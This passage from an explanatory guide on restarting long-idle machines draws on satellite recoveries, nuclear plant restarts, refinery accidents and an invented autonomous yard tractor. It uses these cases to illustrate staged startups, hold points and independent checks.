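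The brakes need a similar check because the software registers only that it sent a command and that the air pressure changed, not whether the brakes are holding. With the tractor on level ground and nobody near the cable, the forklift can pull on it through a cable fitted with a force gauge while the springs hold the parking brakes on. If the tractor weighs 8 tonnes and the steepest ramp at the depot rises one metre in ten, the brakes must hold against about 7.8 kilonewtons, so a test pull of 10 kilonewtons leaves some margin.

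The mechanic must also check that the brakes release. On the invented tractor, the pressure sensor shows enough air to release all of them, but the mechanic can't turn the raised left rear wheel by hand. Its brake, the dragging one from the dispatcher's old queue, has seized. The sensor is accurate, but it measures the air in the line, not the position of the brake.

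## Regaining control from a distance: spacecraft

A satellite's operators cannot turn a wheel to check for a seized brake, as the mechanic did with the tractor, or disconnect the battery, or copy the memory before the system starts. They have old documents, whatever recovery features the designers built in, and at best a radio link. The order of work therefore changes. Operators begin their inspection by listening for a signal, when the power may already be on and the thrusters are still connected. They may have to send commands *in the blind*, without a return signal to confirm that the craft received them. A wrong command can also end the radio contact they would need to correct it.

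### Galaxy 15: a reset that took nine months

Intelsat's Galaxy 15 relayed television to North America from geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. On 5 April 2010 it stopped responding to commands and stopped sending *telemetry*, the measurements controllers use to monitor a craft's condition. Its transmitters stayed on and it kept pointing at the Earth. But Intelsat could no longer correct its orbit, so the satellite began to drift east towards others, rebroadcasting any signal it picked up in its frequency band.

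Intelsat sent Galaxy 15 between 150,000 and 200,000 commands in the first two months, according to The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010). It then sent a stronger signal, meant to overload the satellite's power system and shut it down. Neither approach worked. Repeating a command helps only if each attempt has some chance of getting through. If each command had independently had a one in 10,000 chance, the probability of 150,000 all failing would have been about 3 in 10 million. Something was evidently blocking all of them, so sending more was unlikely to help.

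Intelsat could also wait for Galaxy 15 to shut down by itself. The satellite stayed pointed at the Earth using spinning wheels, which absorb small disturbances by speeding up. Once the wheels reached their limit, the satellite would turn away from the Earth and the Sun, lose power and shut down. Intelsat expected this in the summer, but it didn't happen until December.

In the meantime, Intelsat worked with other operators to protect their satellites. SpaceNews reported in January 2011 that engineers had rerouted signals during 15 flybys. Two of these brought Galaxy 15 within 0.4 degrees (about 300 km) of a neighbouring satellite. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) records a brief interruption on 6 December to satellite data that the US National Weather Service uses.

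On 23 December the battery ran down completely and the command unit reset, as its designers had intended, according to Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*. Clark's *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie* (2011) dates the reset to 17 December. The satellite soon began accepting commands. Intelsat put it in safe mode, which ended the interference, then ran diagnostic tests and loaded new software. In January Intelsat moved the satellite to 93 degrees west for the kind of tests that a new satellite has after launch.

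Lung reports in *Satellites—Galaxy 15 Returns to Service* that Galaxy 15 was a spare by May 2011 and returned to regular service that October. Testing probably doesn't account for the whole delay, because another satellite was already serving the customers and Intelsat had told reporters in January that Galaxy 15 was fully functional, according to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*.

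Investigators blamed a discharge of static electricity that had disrupted the satellite's software. Intelsat ruled out a hardware failure because a restart had cured the fault. Intelsat and the manufacturer wrote three software patches, mainly to keep the satellite responding to commands after another discharge and to switch off its transmitters if it had received no specific ground commands for 21 days.

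In August 2022, Intelsat lost control of Galaxy 15 again. It regained control after four days but lost it the next day, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022). Via Satellite's *Intelsat Loses Command of Galaxy 15 Satellite* (2022) reports that Intelsat thought space weather had probably locked up both units that handle commands. The patches therefore did not prevent a second loss, though the fault may have been different. The transmitters shut off on 31 August, 21 days after the trouble began. Rainbow (2022) reported that the satellite was still drifting but was much less likely to interfere with its neighbours' signals.

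The automatic shut-off was useful because it didn't depend on anyone diagnosing the fault correctly. Any system that operates out of reach should have one. The short-lived credentials planned for the invented tractor work on the same principle.

### Salyut 7: sending people to look

The Soviet space station Salyut 7 lost all power in 1985 while nobody was aboard. Ground controllers had no telemetry to explain why, so two cosmonauts, Vladimir Dzhanibekov and Viktor Savinykh, took off on 6 June to find out.

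As the crew approached Salyut 7, they saw that it was rolling slowly and its solar panels pointed in random directions. They flew around it to check for damage, matched its rotation and docked by hand. They used electrical contacts in the docking ring to confirm that the station had no power. They sampled the air before opening the hatch and found it very cold but breathable. Frost covered the walls and instruments and could have caused a short circuit, according to Astronomy's *The forgotten rescue of the Salyut 7 space station*.

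Dzhanibekov traced the failure to one sensor in the system that turned the solar panels towards the Sun. Without it, the batteries had stopped charging. A separate radio fault had kept mission control from noticing, as Spacefacts' *Resident Crews of Salyut 7* explains. Two of the eight batteries were beyond repair and the rest were flat. The cosmonauts connected the usable ones to the panels, then used their own spacecraft's thrusters to turn the station towards the Sun.

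The crew turned on the air heaters on 10 June and had the station's pointing system working three days later, which allowed a supply ship to dock. But they left the wall heaters off until the frost had evaporated, because meltwater could have run into the equipment. The humidity didn't return to normal until the end of July.

Something similar can happen on the ground. If the buyer moves the tractor from a freezing yard into a heated workshop, moisture from the warm air will condense on its cold electronics. The electronics should warm up and dry before anyone switches the tractor on.

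### How SOHO's operators lost it during a recovery

The Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO), a joint ESA and NASA mission, observes the Sun from a point about 1.5 million km from Earth. Its operators lost contact with it on 25 June 1998 while trying to bring it out of safe mode. The agencies' joint investigation board found no fault on the spacecraft and attributed the loss to errors made on the ground (NASA/ESA, 1998).

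SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its rotation about the axis that points at the Sun. It used Gyro A for control in safe mode and Gyro B to detect excessive rotation. A revised command sequence had switched Gyro A off to reduce wear, but it omitted the instruction that would have let safe mode switch the gyro on again. Another sequence left Gyro B on a setting that made its readings 20 times too high, which put SOHO into safe mode at 23:16 Universal Time on 24 June. The operators corrected Gyro B's setting but didn't check whether Gyro A was spinning.

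They then began the recovery, which relied on Gyro A. SOHO's software, like Hitomi's, corrected the gyroscope's readings for a small error. Gyro A was switched off and read zero, so the correction produced a false rotation of about 0.6 degrees per hour, calculated from the board's timeline. After a quarter of an hour, this had added up to about 0.15 degrees, and the thrusters fired to correct it. Within a minute, SOHO was really rotating, fast enough for Gyro B to trigger safe mode again.

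The operators now had one gyroscope that showed no rotation and another, Gyro B, that showed some. They quickly decided that Gyro B was faulty and switched it off. But Gyro B was right, and it also provided the protection against spinning too fast. On the next recovery attempt, the thrusters kept accelerating the rotation. Telemetry stopped at 04:43, less than five and a half hours after SOHO first entered safe mode.

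According to NASA/ESA, checking Gyro A at any point in those hours would have prevented the loss. SOHO had saved its last three sets of telemetry from before it entered safe mode, which would have shown that Gyro A was off. The written procedure required operators to read them, but nobody did. The control centre had no convenient way to display them, a problem reported in 1994. Switching off Gyro B as faulty should also have required a formal review, but none took place.

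The operators had time for all this, because SOHO's designers had meant safe mode to allow at least 48 hours to understand a problem. But they started the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes, because they wanted to get back to a crowded schedule. In March, a similar shortcut had put SOHO back into safe mode without lasting harm, and the board thought this had made the operators overconfident.

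### Thawing SOHO

Vandenbussche's *SOHO's Recovery* describes how a team from ESA, NASA and their contractors recovered the observatory. They began by running a simulation based on a few minutes of telemetry from before the loss. It predicted that SOHO would settle into a spin about a different axis, with little sunlight on its solar panels. As SOHO moved around the Sun, the direction of the sunlight would change by about one degree a day, and after about 90 days the panels would face the Sun for half of each turn. SOHO would stay near its old orbit until mid-November, so the team could expect enough power before it drifted away.

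Controllers sent commands for at least 12 hours a day and listened for a reply. On 23 July, the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a powerful radar signal towards SOHO, and a NASA antenna in California picked up the echo. The echo confirmed SOHO's predicted position and showed that it was turning about once a minute. On 3 August, antennas began to receive SOHO's *carrier signal*, a plain radio tone that contains no data, in bursts of 2 to 10 seconds.

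The team couldn't decode any telemetry from such short bursts, so they had to charge a battery first. The charger wouldn't stay on at less than 20 volts, so for ten hours they kept sending the command to switch it on. Repetition worked, unlike with Galaxy 15, because each command let a little more charge into the battery. On 8 August they received seven sets of telemetry, then disconnected the battery to save its remaining charge.

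Even finding out SOHO's state used scarce power. The batteries charged only while the spacecraft was using less than 67 watts, and sending telemetry took 105 watts. The team therefore had to alternate between charging the batteries and other operations.

The team then had to thaw the fuel. At least 48 kg of the roughly 200 kg of hydrazine on board had frozen, along with several thrusters and their pipes. Heating the tank took 87 watts even with the telemetry off, so the team checked the temperature only briefly every four hours. Physics World reported at the time that they also had to avoid rupturing the tanks. The first sign of warming came after 13 days. The team had expected thawing the tank to take a week, but it took 275 hours of heating, not counting breaks to recharge the batteries.

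The team considered four ways of turning SOHO back towards the Sun and chose one that left out automatic control of its roll, in case there wasn't enough power. They abandoned a first attempt on 9 September. On 16 September they tested the thrusters, slowed the rotation in three steps, and checked the results for almost an hour. They slowed it in three more steps and checked every subsystem again before triggering the safe mode that pointed SOHO at the Sun.

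SOHO resumed normal operations on 25 September, 92 days after the loss. All 12 instruments worked, although parts of the craft had been through temperatures from about 100 °C to below −120 °C. Two of the three gyroscopes had failed. In December, a review board noted that SOHO had no backup gyroscope and recommended more staff and a phased return to normal operations, according to ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998). The last gyroscope failed later that month, and by February 1999 engineers had written software that let SOHO operate without any. It was still observing in March 2024, when it recorded its 5,000th comet, according to ESA's *Sun watcher SOHO celebrates thirty years*.

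The team was skilled and patient, but the changing angle of the sunlight also helped them recover SOHO. If the spacecraft had tumbled in a different direction, it might not have had enough power before its orbit carried it away.

### ISEE-3: a test that passed for the wrong reason

SpaceNews reported that the group that rebuilt the commands for ISEE-3 made two-way contact on 29 May 2014. To return the probe to its original position between the Earth and the Sun, the group had to change its course before it passed the Moon on 10 August.

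On 2 July, the group fired the thrusters briefly to adjust the probe's spin, and they worked perfectly. Wingo, one of the group's leaders, writes in *We are Now Living in a Science Fiction World* (2014) that this success persuaded NASA to permit the main manoeuvre. On 8 July the thrusters started well, but the thrust soon died away, and the next day they produced hardly any.

Wingo's colleague Keith Cowing told SpaceNews that the early firings had probably used fuel left under pressure in the pipes. "We were a little misled that we got this perfect burn," he said. The test had shown that the thrusters worked but not that more fuel could reach them from the tanks.

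The group also made a mistake with the valves between the tanks and the pipes. These needed a 28-volt supply, which the group's worksheet didn't mention. With the supply off, the valves stayed shut, and the telemetry correctly didn't show them opening. The group assumed this telemetry was dead, like some of the probe's other telemetry. An older operations plan included a check of the valves, but the group consulted it only after the failure.

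The valves seemed to move once the supply was on, but the probe still produced no useful thrust. Wingo asked for help online, and most of the propulsion experts who responded thought it very unlikely that the tanks had lost their fuel and gas, because both of the probe's separate fuel systems would have had to leak. They suspected swollen valve seals or gas bubbles in the pipes, whose heaters had been on since 1987.

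Further attempts also failed. On 24 July the group concluded that the probe had run out of the nitrogen that pushes fuel from the tanks (Howell, 2014, *Vintage NASA Probe Out of Gas, But Still Alive, Private Team Says*). Several instruments still worked, so the group set the probe to transmit their data as it flew past the Moon and away.

A mechanic could misjudge the tractor's brakes in the same way. If someone has filled the air tanks from a workshop hose, the brakes may release and apply several times even if the tractor's own compressor is broken. The test needs to last long enough to use up that air.

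### IMAGE: rebuilding a control centre

After IMAGE stopped transmitting in December 2005, NASA had one good chance to recover it. Controllers hoped that a long eclipse in 2007 would drain the satellite's battery enough to reset it, as later happened to Galaxy 15. But IMAGE's documents gave two different voltages for the reset, 24 and 21 volts, according to Spaceflight101's *NASA’s Long Dead IMAGE Science Probe Found Alive by Satellite Trackers*. The satellite would fall to 24 volts after 2.2 hours in the Earth's shadow, but reaching 21 volts would take four hours, longer than the eclipse could last. The eclipse passed without a signal, and NASA declared the mission over.

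Nobody was listening for IMAGE when it started transmitting again. Scott Tilley, an amateur astronomer in Canada, noticed the signal on 20 January 2018. He then found it in his own recordings from May 2017, and a Dutch astronomer found it in data from October 2016. A reset during a later eclipse could plausibly explain the signal's return, but NASA couldn't establish the cause.

NASA's *A Detailed Timeline of The IMAGE Mission Recovery* reports that five antennas confirmed the signal's frequency was right for IMAGE. Richard Burley, the former mission director, still wanted to read the satellite's identification number, 166, before treating its identity as certain. This was a sensible precaution, because commanding the wrong craft could do real damage.

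Reading the number took several days because NASA had closed the control centre and the old settings for decoding the data weren't readily available. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab's *Satellite Hunters* (2018) reports that an engineer tried different settings for about eight hours over two days before finding a combination that worked. Meanwhile, Burley borrowed a tape reader from the SOHO mission to try to read 16-year-old data tapes. The first decoded telemetry showed a fully charged battery and a satellite in generally good health.

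The signal disappeared on 24 February, before the team had the software ready to switch on the instruments. Two NASA antennas weren't ready to send commands until April, according to Hatfield. In May the signal grew strong again, but IMAGE acknowledged only a small fraction of the commands the team sent from one antenna, and none from the other, before contact failed again.

If the ground software had been ready, the team would have had about five weeks to command IMAGE while its signal was strong. That might not have saved the mission, given how poorly the satellite responded in May, but keeping the software would have cost little. Anyone who retires a system that could restart should keep its command list, decoding settings and identification number, and should check every few years that a current computer can still read and use them. The credentials for commanding the system need more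 protection, because anyone who finds them could take control of it.

### Satellites that restart by themselves

Some satellites start transmitting again without help. LES-1, an American military test satellite launched in 1965, stopped transmitting in 1967, and a British radio amateur picked up its signal in December 2012. AMSAT-OSCAR 7, an amateur radio satellite, went silent after its battery failed in 1981, and listeners heard it again in 2002.

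LES-1 may have resumed transmitting because its batteries deteriorated until current from the solar panels could pass straight through them to the transmitter. The satellite would then come on whenever it was in sunlight. If so, further decay undid the effect of an earlier failure. For machines on the ground, too, a flat battery is no substitute for a lockout, especially if the machine has solar panels or somebody might plug it in.

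### Who may command an unclaimed craft

Anyone with a suitable antenna can listen to a satellite, but that doesn't give them the right to command it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registered a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and its ownership doesn't change because it is in space. The treaty has no rule that lets a finder claim a silent satellite. When Tilley found IMAGE, he emailed the mission's chief scientist.

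The best precedent for transferring control is the agreement between NASA and Skycorp, the company behind the ISEE-3 group. It was NASA's first such agreement for a spacecraft that it no longer used or planned to use, according to NASA. Under its terms:

- NASA had to authorise each stage separately, on the advice of reviewers it chose.
- NASA could withdraw its permission at any time.
- The permission covered only the plan to return the probe to its old post. If that failed, the group would need a new agreement to try anything else.
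- NASA would share the documents it had already found, but it warned that others no longer existed.

These terms would also suit a dormant AI agent on a company's servers. An outsider with the technical skill to revive it could get permission for one stage at a time, while the owner kept the power to stop the work. The arrangement needs an owner who can be reached. If a satellite's operator has gone bankrupt, the finder should contact the country that registered it and shouldn't send commands in the meantime, even with good intentions. Switching off the transmitter, for example, would stop the interference but could remove the only way of contacting the craft.

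An owner may also need permission. When Galaxy 15 drifted in 2022, Intelsat had to ask the US communications regulator for approval to operate it outside its assigned position.

### Comparing the recoveries

Successful recoveries are reported more often than failures, so these cases probably make recovery look easier than it is. The Space Review cites an ESA count from February 2010 of 1,238 known objects in the region around geostationary orbit. Operators had some control over 391 of them, while at least 774 were drifting or otherwise uncontrolled. The uncontrolled objects included spent rocket stages and retired satellites, so this count doesn't give a failure rate for recovery. Estimating the chance of success would require counting every serious recovery attempt, including failures such as MAVEN.

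The times in the table also have different starting points, because the teams were trying to do different things.

| Craft | Cause of silence | First action | Time to recovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy 15 | Static discharge disrupted its software | Repeated commands | Almost 9 months from loss to renewed control | Back in service in October 2011; lost again in August 2022 |
| Salyut 7 | A failed sensor stopped the batteries from charging | Inspection from outside | 7 days from the crew's launch to a working pointing system | Station usable again |
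| SOHO | Operators' errors during a recovery | Repeated commands and a search for its signal | 92 days from loss to normal operation | All instruments working; all gyroscopes eventually failed |
| ISEE-3 | NASA had stopped using it | Agreement with NASA | 8 days from the agreement to two-way contact | Some instruments working; course change failed |
| IMAGE | Probably a tripped power supply | Confirming its identity | 10 days from discovery to readable data | Lasting control never regained |

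## Starting in stages: what industrial plants show

SOHO's rescuers paused to check their results before they finished slowing its rotation. Nuclear and chemical plants write pauses like this into their startup plans. At a *hold point*, nobody may start the next stage until the plant meets conditions set in advance and a named person approves.

### Designing a hold point

Each stage should add only one source of energy or one function. If an owner switches on five functions at once and the machine misbehaves, any of the five could be at fault, or any of the ten pairs could be interfering with each other, which makes 15 possible explanations. If the owner adds the functions one at a time and the trouble starts with the third, the three most likely explanations are the third function alone, a conflict between it and the first, and a conflict between it and the second.

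Before the startup begins, the owner should write down four things for each stage:

- the entry conditions, such as a finished repair or a working emergency stop;
- a test that a faulty machine would fail;
- the abort criteria;
- the way back to the previous stage.

The machine must also be able to wait safely at each stage. For example, some chemical mixtures are less stable halfway through heating than before it. The hold point for these mixtures belongs before heating starts, because pausing halfway may make matters worse.

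### The operating modes at Palisades

The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan is partway through a startup of this kind. It stopped generating power on 20 May 2022, and Holtec took it over to dismantle it. In early 2023, Holtec began discussing a restart with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Palisades could become the first US nuclear plant to return to service after its owner had planned to decommission it.

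In July 2025 the NRC (2025) gave Holtec permission to load fuel, but the plant still had to meet further requirements before it could start. Reactors of this type then move through a series of operating modes, numbered in descending order from 6.

| Mode | Condition of the reactor | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 6, refuelling | Fuel in the vessel, lid not fully bolted | Nuclear fuel |
| 5, cold shutdown | Lid bolted, water below 93 °C | A closed vessel |
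| 4, hot shutdown | Water above 93 °C | Heat and pressure |
| 3, hot standby | Hotter still, up to working temperature | Full working pressure |
| 2, startup | A self-sustaining chain reaction at very low power | Nuclear heat |
| 1, power operation | More than about 5% of full power | The generator, then rising power |

The pumps that circulate the water also heat it, so it gets hot before the chain reaction starts. A leak that appears only at full pressure should therefore show up in Mode 3, while the operators can still cool the plant down and repair the leak. Cooling the plant down is harder after the reactor has run at power. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterwards.

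World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported on 30 November that the plant had reached Mode 5, with all 204 fuel assemblies loaded. Holtec still had to test the control and safety systems, heat and pressurise the coolant, start the chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power.

### Cracked tubes and a missing inspection

The plant's licence includes a hold point between Mode 5 and Mode 4. Before moving to Mode 4, the operator must plug or repair every inspected steam generator tube that is too badly damaged, according to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2025). Hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through these tubes and boils clean water outside them, so a cracked tube can let radioactive water into the steam.

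Several similar numbers have circulated about the tubes, and they count different things.

| Number of tubes | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 16,438 | All the tubes in the two steam generators, often rounded to 16,000 |
| 617 | Tubes plugged as a precaution before the generators entered service |
| 1,159 | All tubes plugged by the end of the 2020 inspection, including those 617 |
| 1,163 | Tubes with signs of stress cracking in 2024 |
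| 701 | Further candidates for plugging on a preliminary list in September 2024 |

The figure of 1,163 comes from Nuclear News' *Palisades steam generator repairs on NRC docket* (2025). Its closeness to 1,159 is a coincidence. The figure of 701 came from inspections that were still going on, which may explain why it is lower. By any of these counts, the damage was much worse than in 2020, when the previous owner, Entergy, plugged 63 tubes.

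Operators normally protect idle steam generators by *wet layup*, filling them completely with chemically treated water so that little metal is exposed to air. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2025), Holtec concedes that it did not maintain wet layup immediately after the shutdown. Five groups opposed to the restart argued that this omission corroded the tubes and that only new steam generators would be safe. Their engineer, Arnold Gundersen, also argued that the sleeves Holtec proposed as a repair would stress the tubes and cause more cracks.

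The board refused the groups a hearing. Holtec had asked only for permission to use sleeves, and the groups had given no technical reason why a sleeve's success would depend on who damaged the tube or when. The board also found that they had not properly challenged Holtec's tests of the sleeves. It therefore did not decide whether the lack of wet layup caused the cracks.

That may be impossible to establish now. Entergy skipped the usual tube inspection in May 2022 because it was closing the plant for good, so the previous measurements were from autumn 2020. The cracks could have grown during the last year and a half of operation, during the two idle years, or both. An inspection at shutdown would have shown how much they grew in each period. The invented yard tractor's service log has a similar gap.

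### Repairing the tubes with sleeves

Plugging a tube takes it out of use, and plugging all 701 candidates would have exceeded the limit for one of the generators. A sleeve is a slightly narrower tube that workers insert into the damaged one and expand against its wall, so that water can still flow through. The NRC approved this repair on 30 October 2025, with conditions:

- No sleeve may stay in service for more than ten years of operation.
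- The operator must inspect every sleeved tube in use by the end of the first refuelling stop after the restart.
- At each later refuelling stop, it must inspect at least half of them, and more if it finds certain flaws.

Holtec calls sleeving an industry-proven method, and NRC staff said that plants had used it thousands of times. Paul Klein of the NRC staff pointed out that new steam generators can have tube problems too. Kraig Schultz, a local opponent, objected that sleeving puts short-term savings ahead of long-term safety. Michigan Public's *Regulators express concerns over "very, very demanding" timeline for Palisades approval* (2025) reports these views.

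The record at other plants is good evidence that sleeves work, but weaker evidence about the thousands of unsleeved tubes at Palisades, which also sat idle without the usual protection. The critics are also right to raise the long term, because Holtec expects the plant to run for at least another 30 years and the current licence allows each sleeve to be used for only ten.

### A fuel assembly that ordinary equipment couldn't lift

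Fuel loading at Palisades began on 30 August 2026 (Nuclear News, *Fuel loading process begins at Palisades*, 2026). On 21 September, Holtec announced that loading had stopped because a fuel assembly had tilted after the loading machine released it. The NRC verified that the fuel rods inside were intact (gHale, *MI Nuclear Plant Seeks to Move Tilted Fuel Assembly*, 2026). Documents about the recovery described "significant bowing" of the assembly (Combs, *Palisades proposes method to retrieve 'tipped nuclear fuel assembly', but concerns remain*, 2026).

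The machine that lowers fuel assemblies can normally lift them out again, but it couldn't lift this one. Holtec had a special lifting device designed and built in two weeks, and the NRC approved a one-time change to the plant's licensing basis so that Holtec could use it. By 26 October the assembly was in the used fuel pool, according to World Nuclear News' *Tilted fuel assembly retrieved from Palisades plant* (2026). Holtec's chief nuclear officer said the team had done the work safely and without error. Stopping was the right decision, but operators should plan how to reverse a stage before it begins, including how to recover a load that ends up in the wrong position.

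This delay followed earlier ones. At the start of 2025, Holtec expected to generate power that October, a schedule that an NRC engineer called "very, very demanding". In late October 2026, US energy secretary Chris Wright said he hoped for a restart by the end of November and predicted one by the end of the year (Arney, 2026, *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*). At the end of November, the reactor was still in cold shutdown.

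### Whether people feel free to stop the work

Hold points depend on people who are willing to report bad news. On 13 October 2026, the NRC told Holtec that it had found a "chilled work environment" in two departments, supply chain and quality assurance. Employees there were hesitant to use every available route for raising safety concerns for fear of retaliation. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026) adds that managers already had information that could have alerted them to the problem, and that the steps taken so far had not solved it.

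The inspectors found no violations, and most of the staff they assessed felt free to speak up. The NRC remained confident in the restart because other safeguards, such as independent checks of the work and supervision, were in place. It asked Holtec to have outside experts assess the problem and to submit a plan for that assessment within 30 days.

The NRC's confidence is reasonable, but these are bad departments to have this problem in, because supply chain staff are well placed to notice a wrong part and quality assurance staff to notice a missing test. If they keep quiet, a manager at a hold point may see a complete set of signatures and have no reason to look further. Holtec added independent oversight when it set up a nuclear safety review board on 3 August, but that was less than four weeks before fuel loading began.

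In a separate inspection, the NRC found that Palisades had broken rules on radiation exposure. It rated the violations as having "very low safety significance", and the company said it was taking the problem seriously, according to *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (Dwyer, 2026).

### Two opposite alarm faults at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6

Unit 6 at Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant completed its restart in 2026 after a much longer idle period of 13 years and 10 months. Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) owns the reactor and also ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In a September 2025 survey, about 60% of residents of the surrounding prefecture opposed the restart.

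The first problem came during a test of the control rods in January, when an alarm failed to sound. Tepco found wrong settings, corrected them and confirmed on 18 January that the alarm worked, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco delays restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*. Tepco then put off the startup by a day.

Tepco started the reactor on the evening of 21 January. Operators began withdrawing its 205 control rods in batches of 26. At 00:28 the next day, during the third batch, an alarm signalled a fault in the drive of one rod. By then 52 rods were out and the chain reaction was sustaining itself, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The operators stopped withdrawing rods. Replacing a component didn't clear the alarm, so the plant's head, Takeyuki Inagaki, decided to shut the reactor down while engineers looked for the cause.

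They found that the current in one of the motor's three supply wires had risen slightly late. The delay was within the normal range, but the inverter that powers the motor registered it as a fault. World Nuclear News' *Tepco prepares for restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa unit* explains that the inverter was new in 2023 and had an extra detection function to help engineers diagnose faults. Tepco switched that function off on every control rod drive, then operated the drives one by one to check them. The problem came from the new equipment rather than from 14 years of decay, so an owner who replaces old parts before a restart should test the replacements as carefully as the old equipment.

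Testing the drives one at a time could not show what would happen when many of them moved together. Operators can move many together only during a startup, so Tepco planned to make that check during the next attempt, on 9 February. It also planned to generate power for a few days, then shut the reactor down again and look for anything abnormal before the final inspection. This hold point is useful because some parts show damage only after they have been hot and under load.

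On 12 March another alarm indicated a small electrical leak from the generator. Tepco replaced a damaged part and resumed generation later that month (World Energy, *Tepco Restarts No. 6 Reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant After Part Replacement*, 2026). Commercial operation began on 16 April (Nuclear News, *Japan’s TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response*, 2026), 49 days after the original target. The reactor had been idle since March 2012, so stopping each time something looked wrong added comparatively little to the wait.

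### Texas City: signing for checks nobody had finished

An explosion during startup at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published its investigation in 2007.

Operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after a maintenance shutdown. They pumped liquid in for about three hours while the valve that should have let it out stayed closed. The tower's level gauge could measure only about the bottom three metres, and it was badly calibrated. Shortly after 1 p.m. it showed less than three metres and falling, when the liquid was about 48 metres high. A separate high-level alarm had failed, and the glass window for checking the level by eye was too dirty to use.

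The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top and forced open the relief valves. It then erupted from a vent stack that was open to the air, and the vapour ignited. The dead were in or near temporary office trailers close to the stack. They had no part in the startup, and nobody had warned them about it.

BP's rules should have stopped the startup earlier. The company required a safety review beforehand but didn't hold one. Technicians had begun to check the instruments and alarms, but supervisors told them there wasn't time to finish. A supervisor then initialled the procedure as though the checks were complete, so the hold point failed even though it had a named person and stated conditions.

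A simple calculation could have exposed the false reading. Liquid was entering at about 20,000 barrels a day, which raises the level in a tower 3.8 metres across by more than 11 metres an hour if none leaves. After three hours, the level should have been above 30 metres. But the control screen that showed the flow in did not also show the flow out. As with Hitomi's sun sensor, a check that didn't rely on the faulty estimate was available, but nobody used it.

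The CSB also found abnormally high liquid levels and pressures in most of the tower's startups over the previous five years. Operators filled the tower above the level in the procedure because they feared that too little liquid would damage the equipment. Earlier startups had not caused an explosion, so the written limit seemed unnecessary.

### Bayer: a new control system and a bypassed interlock

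In August 2008, a vessel exploded at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. The unit, which made the pesticide methomyl, was starting up after a long shutdown in which Bayer had replaced the vessel and the computer control system. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2011 report, operators hadn't had enough training on the new system, and the unit started before staff had finished checking the equipment.

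The vessel was used to decompose leftover methomyl in hot solvent. Its *interlock*, an automatic device that blocks an unsafe action, was supposed to keep methomyl out until the solvent was hot enough to destroy it steadily. The heater had long been too weak to reach that temperature easily, so staff routinely bypassed the interlock. This time they also failed to fill the vessel with clean solvent first. Methomyl built up and then reacted all at once. As the pressure rose, two operators went to look for a blocked vent, and the vessel burst.

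Tepco also switched off a function that was stopping its startup, but it had much better reasons. It had traced the alarm to a harmless variation in current, a separate function still protected the equipment, and it tested every drive after the change. At Bayer, the interlock was responding to a real danger, and nothing replaced it. Anyone who wants to bypass a protection during a restart should have to show in writing why the alarm is false and what will provide the protection instead. Someone outside the startup team should approve the bypass.

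### How often accidents happen during startup

The CSB has repeated an estimate by an industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, that incidents are five times as likely during startup as during normal operation. A higher risk during startup is very plausible, but the fivefold figure is hard to use without knowing what it compares.

Suppose a plant spends 1% of its time starting up. If the estimate means that an hour of startup is five times as risky as a normal hour, startups account for about 5% of incidents. If it means that five times as many incidents happen during startups as during normal operation, startups account for about 83% of incidents, and an hour of startup is about 500 times as risky as a normal hour.

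The estimate also concerns process plants, where startups often follow planned maintenance by a crew that knows the equipment. It gives no rate for driverless vehicles, AI agents, or machines that nobody looked after while they were idle. It still suggests that startup is riskier than normal operation, so owners should keep away anyone who isn't needed for it, as the people in the trailers at Texas City should have been kept away.

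### Stages for the yard tractor

The danger from the tractor grows mainly with its speed and weight. At 2 km/h, the 8-tonne tractor has about 1.2 kilojoules of kinetic energy. At its top speed of 25 km/h it has about 190 kilojoules, and with a 30-tonne loaded trailer it has more than 900. Speed and load are therefore increased in separate stages. The limits below are examples.

| Stage | What it adds | Before entering | Test | Abort if |
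|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control power | Computers and sensors, with the motors unplugged | Inspection finished; old credentials cancelled | Compare sensors with trusted instruments | A safety sensor is wrong |
| 2. Motor power | Wheels turning on stands | Emergency stop tested | Small commands from a laptop | Anything moves without a command |
| 3. Movement | A person driving by remote control at 2 km/h | Every brake holds and releases | Repeated stops in an empty yard | A stop takes more than half a metre |
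| 4. Driving model, recorded only | The model's outputs while a person drives | Model passes on images from this depot | Compare its commands with the driver's | It fails to detect a dummy in its path |
| 5. Driving model in control | Steering and braking by the model at 5 km/h | Engineer has explained every serious disagreement in stage 4 | Dummies placed and pulled across its path | It touches a dummy, or the supervisor has to stop it |
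| 6. Speed | Up to 25 km/h in small steps | No unexplained faults at 5 km/h | Stops at each speed, wet and dry | Braking distance at top speed exceeds 10 metres |
| 7. Trailer | An empty trailer, starting again at 5 km/h | Trailer's brakes and lights checked | Turning, and reversing into a bay | The trailer swings outside the marked lane |
| 8. Load | Loaded trailers, with a supervisor holding the stop button | Brakes inspected again after stage 7 | Stops on level ground and on the ramp | It rolls back, or a brake overheats |

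The dispatcher stays in shadow operation throughout, and a person chooses every job. Otherwise, either AI model could have caused a strange movement in stage 7. The table doesn't give a number of hours for each stage, because the time needed depends on how rare a failure the buyer needs to rule out.

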